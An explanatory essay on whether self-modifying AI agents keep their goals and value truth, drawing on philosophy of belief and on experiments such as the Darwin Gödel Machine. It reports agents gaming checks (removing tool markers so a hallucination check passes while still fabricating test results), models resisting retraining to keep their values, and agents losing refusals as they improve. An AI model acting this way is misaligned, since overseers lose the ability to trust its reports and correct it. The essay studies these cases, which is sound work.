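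The agent could also get around its goal by changing it to one the box would satisfy. Hibbard's theorem on self-modification, which Everitt and colleagues later strengthened, rules this out if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment can't read or change the agent's program, and the agent adopts a new policy only when it is strictly better. The current policy always picks the best combination of action and successor, so no other policy can be strictly better.

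This proof does not depend on how the agent calculates utility, so it also applies to the reward-seeking agent. That agent will keep using its delusion box and never rewrite itself to pursue a better goal.

Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve the way it predicts, though the theorem may seem to rule this out. The agent can't use its present predictions to judge whether a different way of predicting would be more accurate, so it has to check which model best explains what has already happened. In his framework the agent does this automatically, so its beliefs follow the evidence whatever its goals are. Its goals give it a reason to keep observing, but they don't determine what it concludes from its observations.

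### What each design assumes

Hibbard says his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's. Their self-deceiving agents calculate utility from observations, while his agent calculates it from a model that also accounts for its actions. His agent knows that it has tampered with its sensor and discounts what the sensor shows. This knowledge protects an agent only if its goal makes tampering unattractive. The prediction-seeking agent predicts so well because it, too, knows what it has told the box to do.

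A knowledge-seeking agent needs no description of the world in its goal, so it can start in any environment that a computer program could produce. Hibbard's agent needs a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise," that it can later match to something in its model. If the description matches nothing, or several things, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, but he doesn't say how the matching would work. An ontological crisis would be one way for the matching to fail.

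The evidence for each design is also limited. Ring and Orseau's arguments cover broad classes of agents but aren't complete proofs. Hibbard's proof that his agent avoids delusion covers only tiny worlds with three hidden variables, and he acknowledges he has no proof for agents in general.

Even Hibbard's agent begins by treating knowledge as an end. It can't pursue its real goal until it has a model in which to find John Smith, so its utility function initially rewards it only for learning how the world works, then switches to the real goal. Rewarding learning directly helps at first because an agent that doesn't yet know what its goal refers to can't calculate how useful a fact will be for that goal. Hibbard suggests that in many practical settings the agent should keep some of the initial utility function, either mixed into the real one or during alternating periods.

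An agent whose goal is about the world can therefore resist the delusion box without permanently valuing truth for its own sake. It lacks only a reason to learn things that make no difference to its goal, and giving it that reason has a drawback.

### The price of wanting to know

The traffic program's imperfect test of its rewrite was worth 4.7 to its other goals. Suppose the program also assigns a value of 3 to knowing the test's result. It will now give up as much as 7.7 for the test. If the test requires giving up 6, the program will run it, and its other goals will end up with 5.7 − 6 = −0.3. Installing the rewrite without a test would have given them 1, so they lose 1.3 because the program values knowing the result for its own sake.

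The program would also give up as much as 3 units of value to learn an answer that could not affect anything it did. One such trade does little damage, but there are endless facts to learn. If the program valued each of a million useless facts at 3, together they would outweigh almost anything that could happen on the city's roads. Its designers could limit the total value it places on knowledge, but they would then have to decide which facts should count toward the limit.

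Ring and Orseau's definition makes no such distinction. A fair coin is an excellent source of information for a knowledge-seeking agent, because each toss rules out about half of the environments that were still possible. The agent would gain as much from watching coins as from watching an equally unpredictable physics experiment. It might also create new things to learn. The online reference entry *subgoal stomp* describes a software manager who pays her staff a bonus for each bug they find and fix. Her staff may then work together to create bugs that are easy to fix. Similarly, an agent that gets utility for each thing it learns could scatter objects at random and record where they fell.

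The pursuit of knowledge can also harm other people far more than it harms the agent. Yudkowsky imagines someone asking an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, and in the process kills all humans, including the person who asked. He calls this a *subgoal stomp*, in which pursuing a means defeats the end it was supposed to serve.

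Yudkowsky thinks this could happen in two ways. First, the AI might have a good terminal goal but not look far enough ahead to see that its plan would kill people. He considers this unlikely in an AI able to rebuild the solar system, and expects that an AI prone to such mistakes would make many smaller ones in the laboratory first. As a crude safeguard, the AI could also measure how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think harder about the consequences when the number was large.

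If the programmers instead made the proof the AI's terminal goal, the AI would be making no mistake by its own standard. Yudkowsky holds that programmers should never turn something they want as a means into an end for an AI, because the AI will not receive the reasons that limit how much they want it. For instance, programmers may want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself, but they shouldn't make self-improvement a terminal goal that outranks being Friendly. They should teach the AI that a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, so that it will stop improving itself if this is ever no longer true.

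The entry *subgoal stomp* uses the term slightly differently, to mean replacing an end with one of its means. Its human example is a person who seeks wealth to live better but becomes a workaholic who takes little pleasure in what money can buy. Similarly, a scholar who wants to cure a disease might end up caring only about the theory of it. Like Omohundro, the entry predicts that a sufficiently intelligent AI will resist such a shift.

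The AI company xAI has said it aims to build a maximally truth-seeking AI. This could describe the AI's terminal goal, in which case the designers would have to say what the AI should do when it can learn the truth only by harming people. It could also be a standard for how the AI reasons and what it tells its users. An AI could meet that standard while valuing truth only as a means, or while merely following a rule of honesty.

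### Is truth worth having for its own sake?

Yudkowsky's rule forbids giving an AI a terminal value for truth if people want truth only as a means. If they rightly want it as an end, an AI without that value would lack part of what they care about.

Philosophers who hold that truth is valuable in itself think a belief is better simply for being true, though other considerations can outweigh this. A passenger may be better off with a false belief about her departure time if it makes her miss a plane that is going to crash. In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, Wrenn therefore tests the idea on what Jonathan Kvanvig calls *pointless truths*, which do a person no good apart from being true. For example, it may be true that the number of blades of grass in Wrenn's back yard is prime. Nobody wants to count them, and that doesn't seem to be a mistake.

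Wrenn also presents arguments that truth is valuable in itself. Kvanvig replies that people don't count blades of grass because they have limited time and more urgent things to do. He argues that the ideal for a mind without needs or limits would be to know everything. A being that knew every useful truth but none of the pointless ones would fall short of that ideal, so even pointless truths must have some value. Michael Lynch similarly argues that if believing the truth had no drawbacks, it would be good to believe everything true and nothing else. Kvanvig adds that scientists explore the universe just to find out what is there, which would be hard to justify if truth were valuable only for its benefits.

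Wrenn answers that if truth's value appears only when we give up nothing to get it, that value must be extremely small. Other goods call for some sacrifices. Someone who wouldn't give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* cares too little about beauty. But someone who wouldn't accept a ten-minute headache in exchange for a billion pointless truths isn't making a mistake. If each of those truths had some value, enough of them should be worth the headache. Wrenn concludes that truth has no value in itself, or at most less than any other intrinsic good.

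A defender of truth could deny the premise and say that refusing the billion truths is a mistake, though a forgivable one. Each additional truth might also be worth less than the last, so that the total never reaches the value of avoiding a headache. Wrenn mentions this possibility but sets it aside, because the value of a belief would then depend on how many others the person had, and a thing's intrinsic value isn't supposed to depend on anything else.

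Wrenn also tries to explain why people feel that truth matters in itself even if it doesn't. Caring about truth for its own sake might be good for them, since research without an obvious purpose sometimes leads to useful inventions. Or they might have learned to like truth by association. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson suggest that people come to treat a reliable means as valuable in itself, a process they call *value autonomization*. Wrenn thinks a common bias could contribute to this. People tend to credit their successes to their own skill and true beliefs and blame their failures on circumstances, so they notice truth mostly when things go well. He admits that this explanation is conjecture.

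Wrenn doesn't conclude that people should care less about truth. A designer might think that truth isn't valuable in itself but that it is still good to treat it as if it were, because these are separate questions.

The debate gives designers little help in choosing a number. Wrenn thinks there is no particular degree to which a person ought to value truth, and if he is right, nothing makes 3 a better choice than 0.3 or 300 for the traffic program. Kvanvig and Lynch's thought experiments support only a preference for truth when nothing else has to be given up for it. An agent with that preference would use knowledge to break ties between plans that served its other goals equally well. It would never give up more than 4.7 for the test, but exact ties are so rare that the preference would hardly ever affect what it did.

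Designers would also have to decide whether truth is the right thing to value. Wrenn describes a choice between two oracles that answer pointless questions. One is right 60 percent of the time, but its answers seem implausible and it gives no reasons for them. The other is right 59.9 percent of the time and explains its answers convincingly. Wrenn thinks a person could reasonably choose either. An agent that wanted as many true beliefs as possible would have to choose the first, while one that wanted justified beliefs could choose the second.

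### Would competition turn knowledge into an end?

The designers' choice might not last if agents that loved knowledge tended to outcompete the others. A 2026 forum post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, predicts something like this, though it is more about intelligence and the growth of world models than about truth. The post disputes a strong form of Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. According to Arbital's online reference article *Orthogonality Thesis*, the strong form holds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself.

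The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but argues that competition is unlikely to produce one. When self-improving agents compete in a complex environment, it argues, those whose goals directly involve intelligence, keeping options open and expanding their world models have an advantage. Means that help an agent survive will therefore "harden into ends." A paperclip maximizer would have to keep translating its goal into the terms of each new theory of physics, which would put it at a disadvantage against a rival that simply wanted to become more intelligent.

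One obvious reply is that the paperclip maximizer can do science for as long as science is useful. Arbital's example is that if an alien offered people a million dollars for each paperclip they made, they would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, though they don't want paperclips for their own sake. The post grants that an agent can pursue knowledge without valuing it as an end, but argues that the real issue is which motives will survive long reflection and competition.

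Its evidence comes mainly from people. They evolved with drives such as an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants mapped the radiation left over from the early universe. Curiosity probably did begin as a means, since it helped people's ancestors survive and have children. But those ancestors couldn't calculate how each piece of knowledge would affect the number of their descendants, so a liking for knowledge was a workable substitute. An agent that can estimate the value of information doesn't need one.

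Competition might also favor agents with little knowledge. A commenter on the post points out that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so well. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and steal useful mechanisms from one another, huge numbers of simple agents might defeat a few very intelligent ones. An AI with a narrow goal might instead win early and prevent any further competition, another difficulty that the post considers the main crux. The post answers that the winner would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. These tasks would require a great deal of knowledge, but the AI would not have to want it for its own sake.

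The post lists findings that would count against its argument. One would be that increasingly capable AI models keep their exact training goals even as their understanding of the world changes. Another would be that agents devoted to intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.

The traffic program's test shows when valuing knowledge for its own sake would help in such a contest. If the test is worth 4.7 units, a program that gives up 7.7 for it wastes 3, and a rival that gives up no more than 4.7 has more left for everything else. But suppose tests like this one often lead to unexpected discoveries, so that their average value is actually 8. The curious program will then give up 6 units for a test and gain 2 each time, while its rival skips these tests. The rival would catch up if it noticed the pattern and raised its estimate from 4.7 to 8, which it could do without changing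 its terminal goals.

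## Can a commitment to truth be neither a means nor an end?

An agent that values truth as a means or as an end has to decide how much else to give up for it. Some philosophers think following the evidence involves no such trade, because it is part of having beliefs at all. An agent might also follow a rule against self-deception without weighing each case, or have a design in which its goals can't affect its beliefs. Self-modification is a hard test for all three ideas, because the agent might edit its beliefs, the rule or the design.

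### Reasons to believe and reasons to cause a belief

In a case from the philosopher Roderick Firth, John Doe has an illness that is usually fatal. Lee (2024) adds numbers to the case in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*. John has a 10 percent chance of recovering, which will rise to 30 percent if he believes that he will recover. Even then, his belief would probably be false.

*Evidentialists* hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief. On their view, the benefit of optimism gives John a reason to make himself believe that he will recover, but not a reason to believe it. Making himself believe it is an action, like taking a pill. Nishi Shah, an evidentialist whom Lee quotes, says we answer the question of what to believe by forming a belief, and the question of which belief to bring about by forming an intention or acting. Jonathan Way argues that a reason to believe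 something must be able to serve as a premise in good reasoning. "It would help me to believe that I will recover, so I will recover" is bad reasoning, because false beliefs can help too.

Thomas Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, proposes testing what a belief is based on by asking what would make the person give it up. Suppose an agnostic decides that believing in God has a higher expected utility than not believing. She attends services and spends time with believers until she believes too. Then a despot who persecutes believers takes power. She now has reason to wish she didn't believe, but she still believes. If he had taken power before she was convinced, she would have stopped attending. By Kelly's test, the usefulness of belief was her reason for attending services but not for believing.

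Kelly suggests that this is part of what makes a state a belief rather than an action. He says he isn't confident of this explanation and has no full account of what it is for a belief to be based on a reason, and he claims only to have shifted the burden of argument to his opponents. If he is right, an agent can follow its evidence without valuing truth, because a state based on usefulness instead would not be a belief.

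### Kelly's case against truth as a goal

Perhaps people follow the evidence because they want true beliefs and following the evidence is the best means of getting them. Brössel, Eder and Huber (2013), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, find this view attractive and cite Quine, who called the theory of how people ought to form beliefs "the technology of truth-seeking." Kelly attacked the view in a 2003 paper. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, sets out his argument and the possible replies.

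Kelly has no goal of knowing whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed or whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child. He even has the goal of not knowing how a movie he hasn't seen ends. But if he came across good evidence about any of these things, he would have a reason to believe what the evidence supported. That reason can't depend on a goal he doesn't have. Similarly, if the traffic program's cameras happen to record that a shop has a green door, the video supports believing that the door is green rather than some other color, though neither belief would prevent an accident.

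One reply is that Kelly does want the truth in all these cases but sometimes wants something else more. This may explain the movie case, but he seems to have no stronger desire that would outweigh an interest in Humphrey's siblings. Another reply is that trivial truths help people find important ones, but this is only sometimes true. A third is that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, so anyone who has a belief shares that aim. Kelly answers that hearts aim to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has that aim.

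A defender could also say that we can judge how well a belief would serve the goal of truth whether or not the believer has that goal. Kelly objects that this is no longer instrumental rationality, which depends on the goals a person actually has. According to the handout, many philosophers now reject the assumption that instrumental reasons depend on a person's actual goals.

The trouble with a standard of this kind is that a program may have no motive to meet it. The handout describes a similar objection by the philosopher Grimm. He imagines someone who idly counts the motes of dust on a desk, while distracted, and concludes that there are 18. Calling this belief unjustified seems to criticize the person, not just rate their skill at finding truths, and if they accept the criticism, they seem to have a reason to reconsider. The traffic program, however, could correctly classify its belief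 about the green door as unjustified and have no motive to correct it.

Kelly still allows goals a role in thinking. In his abstract in *Online Papers*, he describes being good at theoretical reasoning as a hybrid virtue that requires sensitivity to two very different kinds of reasons. The traffic program needs both kinds. Its goal gives it a reason to study a dangerous junction rather than shop doors, and what the cameras record there determines what it should conclude.

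### The pragmatist reply

*Pragmatists* hold that the benefits of a belief can be genuine reasons to hold it. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, argues that Kelly's test would rule out many ordinary reasons. Suppose you wear wool socks to go snowshoeing because they will keep your feet comfortable, but after a while your feet get too hot. Your reason for wearing wool has disappeared, but you will still be wearing it until you sit down and take off your snowshoes to change. By Kelly's test, comfort was never your reason for wearing the socks, though it obviously was. Rinard concludes that a genuine reason can work indirectly, by leading a person to take steps toward a state, and that the benefits of a belief can work this way too.

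An evidentialist might say that comfort was only a reason to put the socks on. Rinard thinks this departs too far from how people ordinarily talk about reasons, and that it fails anyway because comfort doesn't directly cause you to put on socks either. You first have to form the intention.

She herself thinks that evidence for a claim is never a reason to believe it merely because it is evidence. She doesn't expect to convert evidentialists and argues only that neither side has an argument that should convince the other. In later work she adds that the rationality of belief should depend on the same things as the rationality of any other state. Singh replies in *Evidentialism Doesn’t Make an Exception for Belief* that evidentialists don't treat belief as a special case.

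Both the agnostic and the snowshoer need time to change their state after the reason for it disappears. A program could avoid this delay. Suppose the traffic program replaces its probability that a rewrite is safe with a number that it constantly recalculates to be as useful as possible. When a high number stops being useful, it drops at once. By Kelly's test, the number is based on usefulness. He could reply that it is therefore not a belief, and he may be right about the word. But the program still uses the number as a probability in its decisions, and will install the rewrite if the number is 1, so an agent can replace its beliefs with something else whatever counts as a belief.

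### What evidentialism leaves open

The evidentialist distinction also leaves an agent free to edit the process that forms its beliefs, because editing is an action. Kelly accepts that it might be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief. The belief would still be irrational, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should make the edit.

Lee agrees with evidentialists about reasons for belief but argues that they have no principled way to advise John. They can't tell him to stay realistic, because nobody has the right to demand that he give up his best chance of survival. They can't tell him to deceive himself either, because people can't normally do that on purpose. An optimistic John might also fail to settle his debts or provide for his children, and he might prefer to spend his last days understanding his real situation.

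An agent that could edit its beliefs would not have the first difficulty with self-deception, and it could calculate the harm from the second. Suppose John values survival at 100 and dying with his affairs unsettled at −x. If he stays realistic, he settles his affairs and his expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If he makes himself optimistic, it is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7x. By this calculation, he should deceive himself if x is less than about 28.6, and nothing in evidentialism shows that the calculation is wrong.

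An agent can even shift its beliefs in a direction it likes without violating any rule of evidence. Kelly points out that a perfectly rational believer could investigate only the questions where the current evidence is unwelcome. Suppose the traffic program wants to believe that its code is sound. It has 100 modules and accepts a module as sound when the probability that it is sound is above 0.5. Half of the modules have a probability of 0.6 and half 0.4, so it accepts 50. It then tests only the other 50. Each test is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2, so the program ends up accepting about 75.

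Each of these probabilities is correct given the evidence, and their average is 0.5, so the program should still expect 50 of the modules to be sound. If it had also tested the other half, and each result had moved the probability to 0.8 or 0.4, it would have accepted 25 fewer modules. A commitment to truth therefore requires a willingness to look for evidence that might be unwelcome, as well as following the evidence one has.

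### Can an agent choose a useful falsehood?

John needs to know his real chances to do his calculation. Yudkowsky builds an argument on this in his 2007 essay *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*. The title comes from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which an official burns a photograph and then says he doesn't remember it. The prisoner watching him realizes that the official may really have forgotten both the photograph and forgetting it.

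Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a person could decide when to be rational and choose whichever biases would make them happiest. To choose well, they would need to know accurately what each bias would lead to. They would then have to forget what they knew, and forget having forgotten it, which he doubts anyone can do. If they stay biased without working out the consequences, they are choosing blindly. His example is a driver who overrates his skill and doesn't wear a seat belt. The driver may be carefree for a year and then crash. He can't weigh that risk against his peace of mind unless he knows how well he really drives.

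The argument requires a little too much knowledge. A driver could know from statistics how overconfidence affects drivers in general and rationally decide not to find out how well he himself drives, just as people accept other gambles without knowing how they will turn out. But his decision would still depend on true beliefs about the effects of overconfidence.

A program can easily learn the truth, work out that believing a falsehood would be better, and then delete both the truth and the record of the deletion. Suppose the traffic program cannot yet adjust its planner directly. It discovers that its planner would search longer if it believed that its plans for clearing traffic jams work nine times in ten. The plans would then work four times in ten instead of three, which would prevent 10 accidents a year. The program checks every decision that uses the estimate and finds that the false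 figure would also cause 4 accidents a year. It expects to prevent 6 overall, so it installs the false figure and erases the true one.

The program met Yudkowsky's condition, since it knew the truth when it chose. But it could check only the decisions it had thought of. Suppose the city later offers to withdraw the police officers who direct traffic when a plan fails. The program accepts only because it no longer knows its real success rate, and there are 100 more accidents that year. Erasing the truth was therefore a good bet only if the yearly chance of such a decision was below 6 percent. Yudkowsky warns that people who consider a step like this check their memory for dangers, find none, and conclude that there are none. A program that can delete its memories perfectly could make the same mistake.

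The program would also have trouble keeping the false figure. Suppose it starts out thinking a success rate of nine in ten is 1,000 times as likely as the true rate of four in ten. In ten attempts, the plans typically work four times and fail six. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the false rate by 0.9/0.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.6. After ten attempts, the odds have fallen from 1,000 to about 0.55, so the program thinks the false rate is probably wrong. To keep believing it, the program would have to stop counting failures or invent excuses for them, and either habit would affect its other beliefs. Lee makes a similar point about John, whose optimism is likely to collapse whenever he faces the evidence again.

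Supposing something false would often be as useful as believing it. Kelly thinks that supposing something, unlike believing it, can be rational because of its consequences. For example, people may plan for an unlikely disaster by supposing that it will happen, because it would ruin them if they were unprepared. Likewise, the traffic program's planner could search as if plans worked nine times in ten, while the program used the true success rate to decide about the police. This resembles Soares's compartments, except that the program doesn't have to believe anything false.

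### A rule against self-deception

A program that knows it may overlook something could adopt a rule never to give itself a belief that its evidence doesn't support. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky calls such rules *injunctions*. He describes a traveler who follows a similar rule, always leaving early for the airport.

Suppose the traffic program will meet 1,000 cases in which a false belief looks worth adopting. In 100 of them it is right, and the belief would gain it 20. In the other 900 it has overlooked something and would lose 5. If it acts on its judgment every time, it gains 2,000 and loses 4,500, a net loss of 2,500. If it follows the rule, it gets 0. The rule is better as long as fewer than one in five of the apparent opportunities are real.

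An ideal agent would not need the rule. It would remember in each case that nine out of ten such opportunities are mistakes, calculate an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5, and refuse. The rule is for an agent that knows this in general but forgets to apply it when a particular case looks convincing. It makes up for unreliable judgment, which a program may have even if its resolve never weakens, rather than for weak resolve, as in Yudkowsky's example of the person who swears never to break a promise.

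The rule is still a means, because the program follows it for its consequences. If the program's judgment improved until 300 of the 1,000 opportunities were real, ignoring the rule would gain 6,000 and lose 3,500, and the program would have a reason to drop it. But the program would have to count its past successes and failures correctly to know that its judgment had improved. A traveler who leaves late and misses a flight learns from the mistake, but a program that wrongly gives itself a false belief may use that belief to judge how the edit turned out. It might conclude that such edits nearly always succeed, and abandon the rule.

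The program therefore has more reason to be cautious about dropping this rule than most others. It could leave the counting to its programmers, whose beliefs it can't edit. It could also refuse to consider changing the rule while it has a particular false belief in mind, so that it has to rely on its general record. Neither precaution is secure if the program can remove it as soon as a tempting case appears. The program has to understand in advance why it should trust the rule more than its own judgment in such a case.

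### Keeping beliefs out of the goal system's reach

Designers could instead separate the code that forms beliefs from the goal system. The goal system would read the world model to predict the results of actions but could not change it. Everitt and colleagues' model and Hibbard's both assume this separation.

The separation keeps preferences out of the calculation of probabilities, so it prevents wishful thinking, which Kelly describes roughly as believing something because things would be better if it were true. Even slight wishful thinking can change a decision. In the first traffic example, the program kept its old code, worth 0.7, because it gave the rewrite a 0.6 chance of having the right goal. Suppose a flaw in its design doubles the weight of whichever possibility the program prefers. The probability becomes (2 × 0.6)/(2 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.75, which is above 0.7, so the program installs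 the rewrite.

But the goal system still chooses the program's actions, which affect the evidence the program receives. The program can test only the doubtful modules, point its cameras away from a dangerous junction, or use a delusion box. In each case, the belief-forming code may perfectly process whatever it receives.

Once the program can rewrite its own code, its goal system can choose to remove the separation. An agent that predicts the effects of its edits and judges them by its present beliefs will usually leave the separation in place, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. It would probably also reinvent the separation if an accident destroyed it, as Yudkowsky's AI would reinvent a fast sorting algorithm. But it would have a reason to remove the separation whenever it expected a false belief to serve its goals better, as optimism does for John. It could also leave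 its own design alone and build a successor without the separation. The design alone therefore protects the agent's beliefs only until the agent can change it, after which the agent also needs a reason to keep it.

Permanently sealing off the belief-forming code would have a cost too, because the program could not repair its mistakes. The designers might allow repairs but require the program to choose them by accuracy on past data, regardless of which beliefs would be convenient. Suppose the program is considering a new way of forecasting dangerous traffic and compares both methods on last year's records:

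| Method | Wrong forecasts on 360 ordinary days | Wrong forecasts on 5 foggy days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| New | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The new method is more accurate overall, but the present one is better in fog, when a wrong forecast is most likely to cause a crash. If the program counts each error in fog ten times, the present method's errors total 7 and the new one's total 33. The weight of ten comes from the program's goal, so even a test of accuracy depends partly on that goal. The program can use its goal to choose which forecasts matter most and still use the records to determine which method made them better. But this works only if the program sets the weights before it sees the results. If it can change them afterward, it can give foggy days a weight of zero and adopt the method that fails in fog.

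## What have experiments with language models and self-rewriting agents shown?

Nobody has built a seed AI, so all the experiments have used less capable systems. Most of the experiments use *language models*, neural networks trained to continue text. A language model's behavior depends on its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its context (the text it is working from). An agent built on a language model adds ordinary code that lets the model run commands, use tools and save notes.

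These agents have no explicit utility function, so experimenters can't directly check whether an agent's terminal goals have changed. They have to measure its behavior instead, and a change in its beliefs can alter that behavior even if its goals stay the same.

### How far present systems resemble a seed AI

AI companies say their models do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic rates its research on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of this work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the March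 figure at 1 percent, so nearly all of the rise came after March.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. Among tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary, and it was evaluating its own systems.

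Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says that AI has not done this yet. A seed AI would also decide which successor to install. The argument for goal preservation is about an agent that makes this decision, and neither company's figures show its models deciding which successor to install.

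### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some research systems change themselves without a person approving each change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses tests in place of the proofs required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The system starts with a single programming agent that can run commands and edit files. At each step, it picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have produced few new versions. The agent studies records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement, and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

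After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20 percent for the original. It had learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing them whole, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. These changes also helped when the agent used a different language model. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon slowed, so the self-improvements seem to have made the agents better at improving themselves further.

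Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behavior in the agents, but the agents could not change the language model itself or the procedure that chose which agents to develop further. The experiment therefore shows that a program can improve through many rewrites without proof that each one helps. It does not show that the program would keep its goals if it could rewrite whatever holds them.

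The archive also made failed rewrites less serious. In a comparison without an archive, each rewrite built on the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full system could return to any earlier agent. One bad rewrite is less of a threat to a long series if something outside the agent keeps the old versions and can recognize which rewrites are bad.

A second experiment shows how a check for bad versions can fail. When its context was very long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up results for tools it had not used. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers asked the system to fix this. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever a tool ran, and a hidden check looked for these markers in the model's own text. Finding them there would mean that the model was imitating a tool's output.

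One version scored 1.67 out of 2 on this check without cheating. Another got a perfect score after two modifications. It removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check found nothing wrong, even though the model was still making up results.

This is like the traffic program installing a rewrite that edits the accident log, and it supports the claim that an agent needs a test its rewrites can't alter. Cheating was more common when the agents could see the check, but hiding it did not prevent the problem. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, and the system would have rewarded it whether it was a deliberate trick or a careless edit, so the result doesn't show that the agent wanted a high score for its own sake.

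Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to develop using a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. A system like this could favor a weak agent that tends to produce strong ones. But unless the measure also covers the descendants' goals, it could also favor a line that gets better at programming while its goals change.

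### What agents lose as they improve

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents still refuse harmful requests after improving at ordinary tasks. In one experiment, a programming agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it used. The researchers then gave it harmful programming requests with these summaries in its context. In another experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds looking for a better sequence of steps for solving programming problems. The best sequence it found made three attempts at each problem and combined them into one answer.

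| What changed | Result on harmful requests | Before | After | After adding a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The final step of the new sequence looked harmless, but it tended to favor the most detailed solution, which could also be the most dangerous. For the agent with a memory, the added instruction was to treat its memories as references and decide independently. The agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and this instruction restored 12.5 of them.

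Neither experiment changed the model's parameters, so any goals stored there stayed the same. The agents behaved differently because they had different text to work from or a different way of choosing an answer. The memory experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the content of the summaries and how much from having more text about programming in the context.

Shao and colleagues also studied models that do change their parameters by training on problems they set themselves. The models gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterward raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. A separate agent that operated a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. These models might have acquired different goals, or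 they might only have lost a habit of refusing that they had learned in earlier training.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about goal preservation applies to agents that predict what each modification will do to them and reject changes that are bad by their present goals. The agents in these experiments didn't evaluate changes this way, so the results don't contradict the theorem. They do support the warning that an agent can accidentally damage itself if it makes improvements without checking for side effects, and that small changes can add up.

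In other experiments, some models acted to keep their present values when told that they would be retrained. This fits Omohundro's prediction better, but it doesn't show that the models have a utility function, or that they would protect their values through a long series of rewrites.

### Changing the stated goal

A language-model agent's instructions are the closest thing it has to a written goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent spent 15 steps trying to maximize profit. The experimenters then rewrote its instructions to make its goal minimizing emissions, but left the record of its earlier actions in its context. They counted it as having adopted the new goal if its average score over the next ten steps was above 0.8 on a measure of how far it had moved away from maximizing profit. Results varied widely between model families.

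An agent that keeps maximizing profit may just be continuing the pattern in its context rather than protecting its old goal. In another experiment from the same paper, models took over a simulation from a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and some drifted from their instructions. These models are unlikely to have been protecting a goal they held earlier, because the earlier actions were not their own. More explicit instructions reduced this drift in certain models.

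Editing an agent's instructions changes only part of what guides it, because what the model learned in training also affects its behavior. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that programming agents depart from their instructions much more readily in some directions than in others. It identifies three factors: how well the instructions fit the model's values, how much pressure there is to depart from the instructions, and how much context has built up.

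*Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. Restoring the description brought the agent's behavior only slightly closer to the original, probably because the agent still had the memories it had formed under the edited description.

Testing this explanation by deleting the memories as well can't show how they carried the change. The model keeps nothing between uses, so with the old description and an empty memory, it receives exactly the same input as at the start, and its behavior is bound to return to normal, apart from random variation. The main result also comes from a single run.

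Even so, the result illustrates Goertzel's distinction between a goal a system stores as a sentence and one it would rebuild after losing that sentence. This agent got its original sentence back but did not return to its original behavior. If the traffic program ran for a month with a mistaken description of its goal, its programmers might have to correct its notes and plans as well as the description.

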